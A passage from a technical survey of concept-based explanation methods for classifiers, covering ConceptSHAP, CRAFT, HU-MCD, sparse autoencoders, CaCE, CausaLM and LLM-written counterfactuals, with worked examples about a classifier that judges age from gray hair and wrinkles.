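      [ |S|! (m - |S| - 1)! / m! ] * [ η(S and i) - η(S) ]
```

The value of concept i is the average rise in completeness when it joins the list, taken over all the orders in which the concepts could join. The values sum to the total completeness, interchangeable concepts get equal values, and a concept that never adds anything gets zero. If two completeness measures are added, their values add as well. No other rule has all four properties.

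These properties make the division fair, but they don't make the values causal effects. Suppose the portrait classifier calls someone old when its score, 0.1 + 0.6G + 0.2W, exceeds 0.5. Gray hair alone gives 0.7 and wrinkles alone give 0.3, so the decision depends entirely on gray hair. The classifier is correct for 80% of people, but judging by wrinkles alone would be correct for 90%. Because g can map "wrinkled" to the activations of a gray-haired person, wrinkles have a completeness of (0.9 - 0.5)/(0.8 - 0.5) = 1.33, while gray hair has 1. Both together give 1.33. The ConceptSHAP values are therefore 0.83 for wrinkles and 0.50 for gray hair, although wrinkles have no effect on the classifier's decisions.

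Part of the problem is that the formula measures accuracy against the true labels. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) instead measure how well the concepts recover the classifier's own outputs. If we score the example by the share of the classifier's decisions recovered, gray hair has a completeness of 1, and wrinkles, which match the decision in 74% of portraits, have a completeness of 0.48. ConceptSHAP then gives 0.76 to gray hair and 0.24 to wrinkles. The order is now right, but wrinkles still get almost a quarter of the credit because they carry information about gray hair.

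An experiment with film reviews shows a similar gap in a real network. Yeh and colleagues found four concepts, each a group of ten-word fragments, with a completeness of 0.97. They then added five fragments typical of one concept to the end of every test review. Blunt complaints, such as "wasting my time", lowered the average score from 0.516 to 0.103. Fragments from a second negative concept, with words such as "not" and "even", lowered it only to 0.364. Yet the second concept had the higher ConceptSHAP value, 0.306 against 0.280. Yeh and colleagues suspect that it helps with mildly negative reviews that the first concept explains poorly. That may well be right, and it means that ConceptSHAP is a poor guide to what would happen if someone edited the text. (The four values sum to 0.901, although the first property requires 0.97, so the figures probably don't come from one exact calculation.)

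### Factorising the activations

A patch of a photograph can show jeans and grass at once. CRAFT allows for this by treating each patch as a sum of concepts. Fel and colleagues begin with all the images that the network assigns to a class, including its mistakes, because they want to explain the network and not the labels. They cut the images into square crops, which need resizing but no fill colour. Many networks see crops during training, so crops should distort the activations less than ACE's segments do. The activations of n crops form a table A, which non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates as the product of two smaller tables:

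```
choose U ≥ 0 and C ≥ 0 to minimise || A - U*C ||²

A: n crops × p activations
U: n crops × r concepts       (how much of each concept a crop contains)
C: r concepts × p activations (the activations that each concept contributes)
```

No entry can be negative, so concepts can only add to each other. The constraint also tends to produce many zeros, so each crop contains only a few concepts. The method requires non-negative activations, which many image networks have. To explain a new image, the user keeps C fixed and solves only for the new row of U. In one case, a network labelled an astronaut on the Moon a "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt and something like ski trousers, which people often wear in photographs of snow-shovelling.

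The choice of layer is a problem here too, because late layers tend to merge the different concepts of a class. CRAFT deals with this recursively. If a concept seems to mix several things, the user takes the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts. Fel and colleagues tested this on 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people. In an odd-one-out test with five crops, the experts found the intruder 70.2% of the time for the original concepts and 74.8% for the sub-concepts, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.18). For the other participants, the figures were 61.1% and 67.0% (p = 0.043). When asked whether a crop fitted the concept or its sub-concept better, about 75% of both groups chose the sub-concept. This second result is less impressive than it looks, because almost any sensible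 subdivision would produce a narrower group that fits its own members better.

To score the concepts, CRAFT multiplies each concept's coefficients by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network. A concept's total Sobol index is the share of the variation in the output that involves this concept, alone or in combination with others:

```
S_i = E[ variance of the output when only M_i varies ] / total variance of the output
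```

M_i is the random multiplier for concept i, and the expectation is over the other multipliers. For a gray-haired, wrinkled person in the portrait example, the output is 0.1 + 0.6M_G + 0.2M_W. Variance grows with the square of the coefficient, so gray hair scores 0.36/0.40 = 0.9 and wrinkles score 0.1, although the effect of gray hair is only three times as large. Unlike TCAV, this score takes the size of the effect into account. Because the multipliers vary independently, the tendency of gray hair and wrinkles to occur together doesn't affect the score, provided that the factorisation has separated them.

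Fel and colleagues checked the Sobol ranking by removing concepts from the activations in order of importance, using more than 100,000 images. The class score fell faster with the Sobol ranking than with the TCAV ranking. The test is somewhat biased towards Sobol because it alters the activations in much the same way as the Sobol calculation does.

A more demanding test is whether the explanations help people predict what the network will do. Participants studied images with the network's predictions and explanations, then guessed its predictions for new images. The researchers divided their accuracy by that of people who saw no explanations, so a value above 1 means the explanations helped.

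| Task | CRAFT | ACE | Best pixel attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a biased network | 1.53 | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| Leaves, which non-experts find hard to classify | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Red fox or kit fox, with complex errors | 0.87 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

For huskies and wolves, participants were right about 94% of the time with CRAFT explanations, compared with 62% without explanations. For leaves, CRAFT was barely better than the best heat maps. For foxes, participants did worse with either concept method than with no explanation. Coherent concepts can therefore reveal a simple bias, but there is little evidence that they help people understand subtler mistakes.

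### Recognisable concepts and complete ones

Treating every activation as a concept would make the explanation complete, in that the predictions could be recovered perfectly, but nobody would understand it. Keeping only the groups that people find clear may leave out much of what the classifier relies on.

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) approaches the problem from the side of completeness. MCD gives each concept a subspace, meaning a set of several directions instead of one, and collects whatever the concepts don't cover in a remainder. If the layer feeds directly into the class score, the score splits into exact contributions:

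```
class score = bias + w·φ_1 + ... + w·φ_k + w·φ_rest
```

Here w holds the weights for the class, and φ_1 to φ_k are the parts of the activations that lie in each concept's subspace. The sum is exact for any choice of subspaces, including random ones, because the remainder contains everything else. MCD therefore measures completeness by how much of w lies in the concept subspaces.

*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) keeps this arithmetic but finds the concepts differently. MCD uses positions on a coarse grid, which often cut across objects. The new method, HU-MCD, uses segments from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network that outlines objects and their parts. Instead of filling the hidden area with a colour, HU-MCD passes the mask through the classifier's layers along with the image and discards activations that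 depend only on that area. It then groups the segments by subspace, setting the number of groups to the average number of segments per image of the class.

In one study, 41 people saw an image with one region highlighted and had to match that region to one of five concepts from the same class. Each participant did this for each of three methods.

| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches (chance is about 20%) | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
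| Concepts that participants called recognisable | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Recognisable and described differently from the others | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |

MCD's concepts were often recognisable but resembled each other, so people could name them but not tell them apart. The result for ACE is far below the 99% in its own study, but that study asked people to spot an odd one out, which is much easier than matching a new image to one of five concepts from the same class. High scores on the easier task are weak evidence that people could use the concepts to explain a new prediction.

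HU-MCD made the concepts clearer without making them less faithful to the classifier. When Grobrügge and colleagues masked an image's concepts in order of importance, the network's accuracy fell faster than with ACE or MCD. When they started from a masked image and revealed the concepts, HU-MCD did at least as well as MCD. But a supplement to *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* gives completeness values of only 0.65 (airliner) to 0.79 (police van). By this measure, the discovered concepts miss 21% to 35% of what determines the class score. The clear outlines also come from SAM, which learned from masks drawn by people. If the classifier relies on something that doesn't follow such outlines, HU-MCD may have no segment that isolates it.

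The supplement also tests the effect of ACE's distortion by running HU-MCD with a gray fill instead of the special mask. The importance scores became less faithful, whether the segments stayed at their original size or were enlarged. The result for enlarged segments is surprising, because enlarging a small segment removes most of the gray around it and should have helped. Grobrügge and colleagues infer that losing the original scale and proportions also makes the scores less faithful.

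Another way to improve completeness is to change what the factorisation tries to preserve. Ordinary NMF reproduces the activations, whether or not they matter for the prediction. *FACE* (2025) adds a penalty when the predictions from the rebuilt activations differ from the originals, and reports more faithful concepts than existing methods on three image datasets. Kůr and colleagues prove how the two aims are related. If the rest of the network can amplify a change in the activations by at most a factor L, then

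```
error in recovering the outputs from the concepts
   ≤ error in the outputs computed from the rebuilt activations
   ≤ L × error in the rebuilt activations
```

Good reconstruction therefore guarantees good recovery of the outputs, but poor reconstruction doesn't rule it out. On a standard ImageNet classifier, with five methods and 5 to 50 concepts, the actual error in the outputs was a quarter of the upper limit at one layer and a tenth at another. One reason is that the lost information lay mostly in directions that hardly affect the prediction. The theorem also applies to concepts that nobody can recognise, and Kůr and colleagues say that meaning has to be evaluated separately.

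### Sparse autoencoders and repeatability

Much of the recent work uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small neural network that learns to reproduce activations by way of a wide hidden layer, in which only a few units are active for any one input. Each hidden unit is a candidate concept. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, set out how this relates to the older methods. All of them choose concept directions D and concept values Z to make the error ||A - Z*D||² small, but they impose different conditions:

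- k-means allows each input part exactly one concept.
- PCA makes the directions perpendicular to each other.
- NMF forbids negative numbers.
- An SAE computes Z with a neural network and limits the number of active concepts.

SAEs can train on far more data than the other methods and use many more concepts. On four large vision models, they also reproduced the activations more accurately than variants of NMF at the same sparsity.

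The weakness of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is that a second run can find different concepts. To measure this, Fel and colleagues match the concepts from two runs as closely as possible and average the cosine similarity of the pairs, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They trained one type of SAE four times on DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, changing only the random seed, and the average was about 0.5. As a first approximation, they take this to mean that half of the concepts reappear in a rerun and the other half are new. But the average would be the same if every concept direction had turned by 60 degrees, in which case no concept would reappear intact. To make the concepts more stable, they require each direction to be a weighted average of real activations. The concepts are then about as stable as those of the older methods, and a slightly relaxed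 version reconstructs the activations as well as ordinary SAEs do.

The problem may be smaller for prominent concepts. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) compares five SAEs, each with 4,096 concepts, trained on a model that relates images to text. The concepts that contributed most to the reconstruction were nearly identical in every run, and almost all of the instability came from those that contributed little. This is more reassuring for someone who wants to summarize the activations than for an auditor, because a rare concept, such as a ruler next to a skin lesion, can contribute little to the reconstruction overall and still determine the predictions for the images that contain it.

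The meaning of a stability score depends on what varied between the runs. *CPG-PAD* (2026), which detects fake faces held up to a camera, reports an average similarity of 97.1% for the top five concepts and 84.4% for all 15. But its factorisation always starts from the same point, so changing the random seed has no effect. The figures show that the concepts stay similar when one setting changes, but they aren't comparable with the SAE results.

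### Naming the concepts

Concept discovery produces groups of image patches without names. In the ACE study, participants described each concept in one word, and on average 56% of them used the most common word or a synonym. For one set of patches, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". These answers are compatible, but they lead to different explanations of the classifier. For example, it should respond to a person seen from behind if it responds to people in general, but not if it responds only to faces.

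People cannot name every concept in a large SAE, whose hidden layer can have more than 100,000 units. The usual solution, according to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026), is to collect the inputs that activate a unit and ask a language model what they have in common. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) applies this to image classification. An SAE extracts concepts from a pretrained image network, and a vision-language model names each concept from its highest-scoring images. The names become the vocabulary of a new classifier that predicts from the concepts.

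How well a name fits a concept depends on the images used to choose it. *AnyBottle* (2026) shows the ten strongest images for a random sample of SAE concepts from six image datasets. Most concepts were easy to recognise and consistent across all ten images. But on skin images, those for "thin dark body hairs on pale skin" varied considerably, and on a dataset of machines, a single concept covered several kinds of vehicle. Even ten consistent images show only where the unit is most active. A unit called "gray hair" might also respond weakly to fog or concrete, and these weaker responses could affect more predictions than the strong ones.

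A single name can also cover a mixture of concepts. Suppose we factorise the two activations in the portrait example, G and W, into a single component. Gray hair and wrinkles are equally common and often occur together, so the best fit gives them equal weight. The portraits that activate the component most strongly all show people with both, so we would naturally call the concept "old age". With two components, NMF would separate gray hair from wrinkles exactly, because some portraits have one without the other. Whether the explanation mentions age or hair thus depends on the number of components, which the user chooses before seeing any results.

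### Changing an activation and changing the world

The importance score of a discovered concept can differ from the effect of the attribute it is named after. For example, removing the "old age" component from a gray-haired, wrinkled person's activations lowers the classifier's score from 0.9 to 0.1, an effect of 0.8 in the model graph. The total effect of being old in the world graph is only 0.52, because some old people lack gray hair or wrinkles and some young people have them.

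The same gap exists for a concept that corresponds to a single visible thing. Setting the jersey concept to zero in the activations doesn't produce the activations of a basketball player in a plain shirt, since a real shirt would add concepts of its own. It also doesn't account for what else would change in the photograph if the game were informal enough to play without jerseys. Random multipliers, like those in CRAFT, can also produce combinations of activations that no photograph would produce, and the network's behaviour on these combinations may have little to do with its behaviour on real images.

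*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* describes an experiment that tests concepts by changing the input. The researchers scattered patches of a class's four most important concepts over a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network assigned more than 80% of these images to the right class, and patches of basketball jersey were enough for "basketball". The network can therefore recognise some classes without the normal arrangement of their parts, but the experiment doesn't measure how much a jersey adds to an ordinary photograph that already contains a ball, a hoop and a court.

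A discovered concept is therefore most useful as a hypothesis to test. For the class "tailed frog", HU-MCD found a concept consisting of human hands, presumably because people often hold these frogs for the camera. The concept's relevance score measures how much the hand-related activations contribute to the class score. Testing how a hand changes the prediction would require photographs of the same frogs with and without one.

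## Estimating the causal effect of a named concept

Photographs of the same frog with and without a hand in the picture would show how much the hand changes one prediction. The Causal Concept Effect (CaCE) of Goyal and colleagues is the average of many such differences, defined as the classifier's expected output under do(C=1) minus its expected output under do(C=0). Some later methods instead report the probability of sufficiency, the chance that adding a concept flips the decision. CaCE is simple to define but hard to estimate, because it requires a second version of each photograph in which only the concept has changed.

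### Known and unknown arrows

Goyal and colleagues write their world graph (concepts → image → output) as three equations, the first of which lets the concepts share causes:

```
(C_0, ..., C_k) = h(noise)
image           = g(C_0, ..., C_k, other noise)
output          = f(image)
```

An intervention overwrites C_0 after h has produced the concepts and leaves the other concepts unchanged. The function f is the classifier, so anyone with query-only access can compute it exactly for any image. The function g covers everything that turns a scene into pixels, including lighting, angle and camera, and nobody can write it down for natural photographs.

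The effect therefore depends on which process g generates the images. Pasting a fixed picture of a car into street scenes differs from photographing streets with real cars, which cast shadows and hide what is behind them. A classifier could respond to one and not the other, so a CaCE value means little without a description of how the images were produced.

For the portraits, the effect can be estimated without making new images by comparing existing ones that agree on every confounder, because age is the only common cause of gray hair and wrinkles. Goyal and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the confounders for natural photographs. Comparing cases with identical pixels does not help, because the classifier gives the same output for all of them.

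### Two ways to get the second picture

The first way to estimate a concept's effect is to control the real process that generates the images. Goyal and colleagues did this with three datasets. They redrew coloured bars and coloured handwritten digits in other colours, and they pasted an object, always at the same size and place, into photographs of bathrooms and showers. They chose bathrooms and showers because the two classes are easy to confuse. With more distinct classes, the object tended to have no effect on the classifier's output.

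The second way is to train a generator, for which they used a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder compresses an image into a short vector z, and its decoder rebuilds the image from z, the class label and the concept label. There are two ways to use it:

- Dec-CaCE draws a random z and decodes it twice with the same class label, once with the concept on and once with it off. It then averages the differences in the classifier's output.
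- EncDec-CaCE encodes a real image, flips the concept label and decodes. It then compares the classifier's outputs for the original and the new image, so it can explain a chosen set, such as the classifier's mistakes.

Neither version needs the classifier's activations, but training the generator requires images with concept labels. The table compares both versions with the true effect and the observed difference in mean output. The percentages are the share of images in each of the two classes that have the concept.

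| Dataset | True effect | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60% and 40% red | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Bars, 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Rooms, 60% and 40% with object | 0.13 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.23 |
| Rooms, 99% and 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 |
| Digits, strongest colour bias | 0.094 | 0.097 | 0.099 | 0.154 |

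The observed difference was too high every time. Dec-CaCE stayed within about 0.06 of the truth, but EncDec-CaCE recovered only about half of the effect in the second and fifth rows and almost none of it in the third. A plausible reason is that the encoder stored traces of the colour or the object in z, so flipping the label only partly changed the picture. Dec-CaCE avoids this because its z doesn't come from a picture.

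In these datasets, the concept is associated only with the class, so the class is the only confounder. This favors the method, because its generator receives the class label as an input. An investigator could remove the same confounding without a generator by comparing the classifier's outputs for red and green bars within each class. That comparison would have been a more demanding baseline than the overall difference.

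### When the generator changes something else

In photographs, a concept is usually associated with other, unlabelled concepts. Goyal and colleagues warn that a generator trained on images of streets may draw cars when someone asks for bicycles. The portrait example shows how much this matters.

Suppose we train a generator on the portraits and give it only the label for gray hair. If it reproduces its training data well, it will draw wrinkles on 74% of the gray-haired people and 26% of the others, as in the collection. The estimated effect is then 0.696, exactly the observed difference, although the true effect is 0.60. A more realistic generator won't help, because this one already reproduces the correlation between gray hair and wrinkles that causes the error. Adding age as a second label and holding it constant would help, since gray hair and wrinkles are unrelated among people of the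 same age. But if smoking or sunlight also affected both, the estimate would still be wrong unless we labelled those too.

Generators can also fail to make the change they were asked for. Let k be the share of hair changes that the generator really makes, and let m measure how far the wrinkles follow, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (at the observed rates). Then

```
estimate = 0.6*k + 0.2*0.48*m
```

A clean edit (k = 1, m = 0) gives an estimate of 0.60. If half of the hair changes fail and the wrinkles do not change (k = 0.5, m = 0), the estimate is 0.30. With k = 0.84 and m = 1, the estimate is 0.60 again, because the failed hair changes and the unintended wrinkle changes cancel out. An estimate can therefore match a known effect even when the edits are poor.

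This is a reason for caution about CelebA, the one natural dataset in the study. Goyal and colleagues trained classifiers to tell men from women on selections of the portraits in which blonde hair was more common among women. The true effect of blonde hair on such a classifier is unknown, so they used an estimate from edits by StarGAN, another image generator, in its place. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men were blonde, the estimated effect was 0.523 with StarGAN and 0.513 with EncDec-CaCE, while the observed difference was 0.752. The agreement between the two estimates is encouraging, but they could also agree and both be wrong if both generators had learned to add makeup along with blonde hair.

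They also propose two diagnostic tests. The first uses the class label itself as the concept, which should have a large effect. The second uses a label assigned by coin toss, which should have none. Their generator for the coloured digits passed both, with 0.152 out of a possible 0.2 on the first and 0.003 on the second. The second test can't detect the error with the wrinkles, though, because a coin toss isn't associated with any other feature that the generator might change along with it. A better control would be a concept that is strongly associated with others but that the classifier is known to ignore.

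Image generators have improved greatly since 2019, mostly through diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step, but researchers must still choose between a strong edit and a clean one. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between faithful causal control and preserving a person's identity. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a generator that lets users switch concepts on and off and adjusts only the relevant regions while "respecting feature correlations". Whether respecting them is desirable depends on why the features are correlated. If wrinkles accompany gray hair because age causes both, an editor that respects the correlation reproduces the confounding.

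### Removing a concept from a text's representation

Text classifiers raise the same problem. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that judges whether a news article is positive or negative. Articles about a controversial politician may contain more negative adjectives, so an investigator who sees low scores for them can't tell whether the classifier reacts to the name or to the adjectives. Rewriting each article to be about a different politician would settle the question, but no program could do that reliably in 2020, so CausaLM changes the representation of the text instead.

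The classifiers in question use BERT, a language model that converts a text into activations, from which a smaller network computes the prediction. CausaLM takes a copy of BERT and continues its training with an altered objective:

```
loss = L_words + L_sentences + L_control - λ * L_treated
```

Training minimizes the loss. The first two terms are for BERT's original tasks, predicting hidden words and whether one sentence follows another. L_control is the error in predicting a concept that the copy should keep, such as the politician. L_treated is the error in predicting the concept it should forget, such as the adjectives. Because L_treated has a minus sign, training adjusts BERT's parameters to increase this error, while adjusting a small added network to reduce it. The weight λ sets how strongly training favours forgetting. Feder and colleagues then train a second classifier on the altered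 copy and compare its predictions with the original classifier's. For each text, they sum the absolute differences in probability over all the classes, then average these sums over the texts.

This takes far more than query-only access. The investigator needs the classifier's underlying language model and its training data, and ends up comparing two classifiers. Retraining changes the estimate, as the portrait example shows. Removing the gray hair while keeping the original classifier would lower the score by 0.6 for the half of people who have it, or 0.30 on average. But a new classifier trained on people's real ages without information about gray hair would rely on wrinkles instead. It would predict 0.9 for people with wrinkles and 0.1 for everyone else. These predictions differ from the original scores only for the 26% of people who have gray hair or wrinkles but not both. The difference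 for each of them is 0.6, so the average over everyone is only 0.156.

To test the method, Feder and colleagues needed texts with known counterparts. They deleted all the adjectives from film reviews and used templates to build 33,738 sentences about people's moods, in which they could swap names and pronouns ("Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym" becomes a sentence about Dan). They also made versions of the data in which the concept was strongly associated with the label. For gender and race, they also compared the method with INLP, which removes a concept from the activations without protecting any other concept.

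| Concept and data | True effect | CausaLM | Observed difference | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives, original data | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.01 | – |
| Adjectives, strong association | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 | – |
| Gender, no association | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.02 | 0.313 |
| Gender, strong association | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
| Race, no association | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.08 | 0.591 |
| Race, strong association | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.19 | 0.650 |

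CausaLM's estimates were within 0.04 of the true effect in every experiment. That accuracy is excellent for large effects but less useful for small ones. When race had no association with the label, the estimate was more than three times the true value, and such cases matter to an auditor looking for slight bias. Part of the excess probably arises because the estimate is a sum of absolute values, so any chance difference between the two separately trained classifiers increases it. The INLP figures show that, without a control concept, erasing everything that helps to predict gender also erases information that the classifier uses for other reasons.

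The comparison in this table is unfair to the observed difference, which averages the outputs for each group before taking absolute differences. The true effect takes absolute differences for each text before averaging. If deleting adjectives makes positive reviews seem less positive and negative reviews less negative, the two changes cancel in the observed difference but add up in the true effect. The gap between 0.01 and 0.397 could arise this way without any confounding.

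### Counterfactuals written by a language model

Within three years, rewriting the text itself had become practical. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) took an intermediate step by training a second model to imitate how a black box responds to original and edited texts. Such a proxy works only for the classifier it imitates. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) instead prompted a large language model to change one concept and keep the confounding ones as they were. Given "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", the model should produce a review with the same lobster and decor and a friendly waiter. The investigator runs the classifier on both versions and subtracts one output from the other. This needs only query access, and the same edited texts can be used with any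 number of classifiers.

Writing a new text for every query is slow and expensive, so Gat and colleagues also offer matching, which uses an existing review in place of an edited one. A small language model picks the review most similar to the original from those with the desired value of the target concept, such as good service. The model is trained to place a review close to versions in which ChatGPT changed only the target concept, close to real reviews with the same values for the confounders, and far from versions in which ChatGPT changed the wrong concept. Matching is up to 1,000 times faster than generation and uses ChatGPT only in training.

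Gat and colleagues tested both approaches on CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews that people had edited one concept at a time. The classifiers predict a probability for each rating from one to five stars, so each edit produces a change in five numbers. The error compares the change from the method's edit with the change from the person's edit:

```
human change     = f(review edited by a person)   - f(original review)
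estimated change = f(review edited or matched)    - f(original review)
error            = average distance between the two changes
```

The table gives averages over five classifiers, 24 types of edit and three distances: the Euclidean distance, the cosine distance (which depends only on direction) and the difference in length.

| Method | One counterfactual | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
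| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Learned matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Random review with the right concept values | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the target value only | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Generated texts did much better than matched ones. Among the matching methods, averaging over ten random reviews (error 0.54) worked nearly as well as using one carefully chosen match (0.52). Matching was limited mainly by a shortage of good candidates. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to the pool, the error of learned matching fell to 0.09, so the method can select a good counterfactual when the pool contains one.

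An average of three different distances has no natural unit, so these numbers can be used to rank the methods, but not to tell how wrong a particular estimate is likely to be. We shouldn't expect them to reach zero, because two people asked to make the waiter friendlier would write different sentences. The small model's lead may come partly from having learned how these particular annotators edit.

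Gat and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for counterfactuals. They call an explanation method order-faithful if, whenever it ranks one change above another, the first has the larger effect. A method based on observed differences can fail this test on the portraits. If a classifier computes 0.1 + 0.6G + 0.2H, where H means that the person wears a hat, and hats have nothing to do with age or hair, the observed difference is 0.2 for hats and 0.288 for wrinkles. The method therefore ranks wrinkles first, although they have no effect. Gat and colleagues prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful, while any method that uses only the observed data will fail in some cases. The first result applies only to edits that have the right effect on average, so it doesn't cover a language model that routinely changes a confounder along with the target.

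A language model asked to change one concept in a text can change others too. In a second test, Gat and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite tweets to suggest a different author. Asked for a teenage girl, it turned a plain statement in favour of feminism into one that begins "OMG, like, I totally need feminism". If a classifier responds differently to the new tweet, the cause could be the author's apparent age or sex, but it could also be the slang, so the test measures the effect of GPT-4's idea of how a teenage girl writes. ChatGPT again had a lower average error than learned matching, 0.39 against 0.59. But the errors were measured against counterfactuals written by GPT-4, so any unintended change that both models tend to make would have counted as correct.

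One remedy is to check each edit before using it. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon et al., 2026) uses a language model to label every concept in the text before and after the edit. The new text is accepted only if the target concept changed as intended and no more than one or two others changed. Otherwise the model tries again, up to five times, with a note on what went wrong. This catches clumsy rewrites, but the check would still accept every portrait in which wrinkles changed along with gray hair, the edits that produce 0.696. The same language model writes and labels the texts, so its labels may miss the side effects it overlooked when writing.

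The alternative is to accept that edits change more than the target concept and correct for this statistically. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, use sparse autoencoders to steer a language model towards texts intended to differ in one feature. They find that simple comparisons of these texts are badly biased, because the feature is mixed up with everything else in the text. Their correction relies on residualisation, which generally means subtracting from one variable the part that others can predict. They study the effects of texts on later outcomes rather than on a classifier's output, but the problem is the same, and a similar correction might well work for classifiers.

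### Which effects need a graph

Some causal effects can be estimated without a causal graph of the concepts, although Gat and colleagues write that every causal estimate requires one. If an image editor can change gray hair and leave the rest of the portrait untouched, the average change in score is the direct effect of gray hair, 0.60, regardless of the causal relations among age, hair and wrinkles. The investigator needs only a list of things to hold constant, or an editor precise enough to hold everything else constant. CaCE, as Goyal and colleagues define it, is an effect of this kind.

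Without edits that change only the target concept, an analyst needs a causal graph to decide which concepts two matched reviews must share. To estimate the total effect, she should not match on all of them, because holding constant a concept that the target influences removes part of that effect, and holding constant a common consequence of two concepts can create an association between them.

Estimating a total effect requires a causal graph even if the text can be edited perfectly, because someone has to decide what else should change. Gat and colleagues illustrate this with a patient who writes to an online doctor about a cough, a sore throat and a lost sense of taste. In their graph, one disease causes both the cough and the loss of taste, and coughing can itself cause a sore throat. To estimate the direct effect of the cough on a diagnostic classifier, they prompted GPT-4 to weaken the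 cough and keep both other symptoms. For the total effect, they prompted it to keep only the loss of taste and added that a cough could affect the throat. They print two of the resulting rewrites. The throat improved along with the cough in one, but the other, by their own reading, did not account for the connection. A correct estimate would need the throat to improve as often as it does in real patients, and they concede that a language model may not have learned that frequency. They suggest weighting the rewrites to match the true frequency, but someone would have to supply it.

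*Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026) first propagates a change to one concept along the arrows of a causal graph, then uses an image generator to produce the result. So far, this has been demonstrated only on a small number of artificial images. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, creates its counterfactual texts in the same order, using a structural causal model.

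The estimated effect depends on the direction of the arrows in the causal graph. If someone assumed that gray hair makes people old and that age then causes wrinkles (G → O → W), they would calculate that giving everyone gray hair raises the share with wrinkles from 26% to 74%, and that the total effect is 0.696. That total effect is wrong under the original graph but correct under this one, and both graphs fit every frequency in the collection equally well. The direction is obvious for gray hair but harder to determine for other concepts. A rude waiter may spoil a guest's opinion of the food, or a bad meal may make the waiter seem rude. The graph that Gat and colleagues use for the restaurant reviews has no arrow between service and food.

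## Discovering concepts by their influence on the prediction

CaCE estimates the effect of a concept that someone has already named, while ACE finds concepts but doesn't estimate how changing them in the picture would affect the classifier's output. Some methods attempt to both find concepts and estimate their effects. They train an image generator whose hidden variables must reproduce the data, and they also require that some of these variables change the classifier's output. A person then changes one variable at a time and names it after what changes in the generated pictures, so nobody has to label concepts in advance.

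### Building influence into a generator

The generator is usually a variational autoencoder (VAE), the kind of network that Goyal and colleagues trained for CaCE. The hidden variables are the numbers in the short vector z that passes from its encoder to its decoder. Training minimises

```
loss = reconstruction error + distance between the encoder's z and the prior
```

The prior is a distribution chosen beforehand, usually independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Keeping z close to the prior lets us generate new images by decoding values of z drawn from it. This loss does not depend on a classifier, so a variable is as likely to describe the slant of a digit as its shape.

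O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, bring in the classifier by splitting z into two groups. The causal variables, α, should change the classifier's output Y, and the non-causal variables, β, should describe everything else that varies in the images. In their graph, α and β both have arrows to the image, which has an arrow to Y. To measure how strongly α affects Y, they use information flow, which Ay and Polani had proposed in 2008:

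```
I(U → V) = sum over u of p(u) * sum over v of
           p(v | do(u)) * log [ p(v | do(u)) / p̄(v) ]

p̄(v) = sum over u' of p(u') * p(v | do(u'))
```

The information flow from U to V is how much our uncertainty about V falls when we learn which value someone has set U to. In the portrait example, we treat the score as the probability that the classifier outputs "old". The output is "old" 80% of the time when everyone's hair is set to gray and 20% of the time when it is set to another colour. If a coin toss decides between the two settings, the output is "old" half the time, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing the setting reduces it to 0.722 bits, so the information flow from gray hair is 0.278 bits. For wrinkles, the two percentages are 60 and 40, and the flow is only 0.029 bits.

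Replacing do(u) with an observation of u turns the formula into mutual information, a measure of association. Gray hair then gets 0.385 bits and wrinkles get 0.179 bits, six times their information flow, because of confounding by age.

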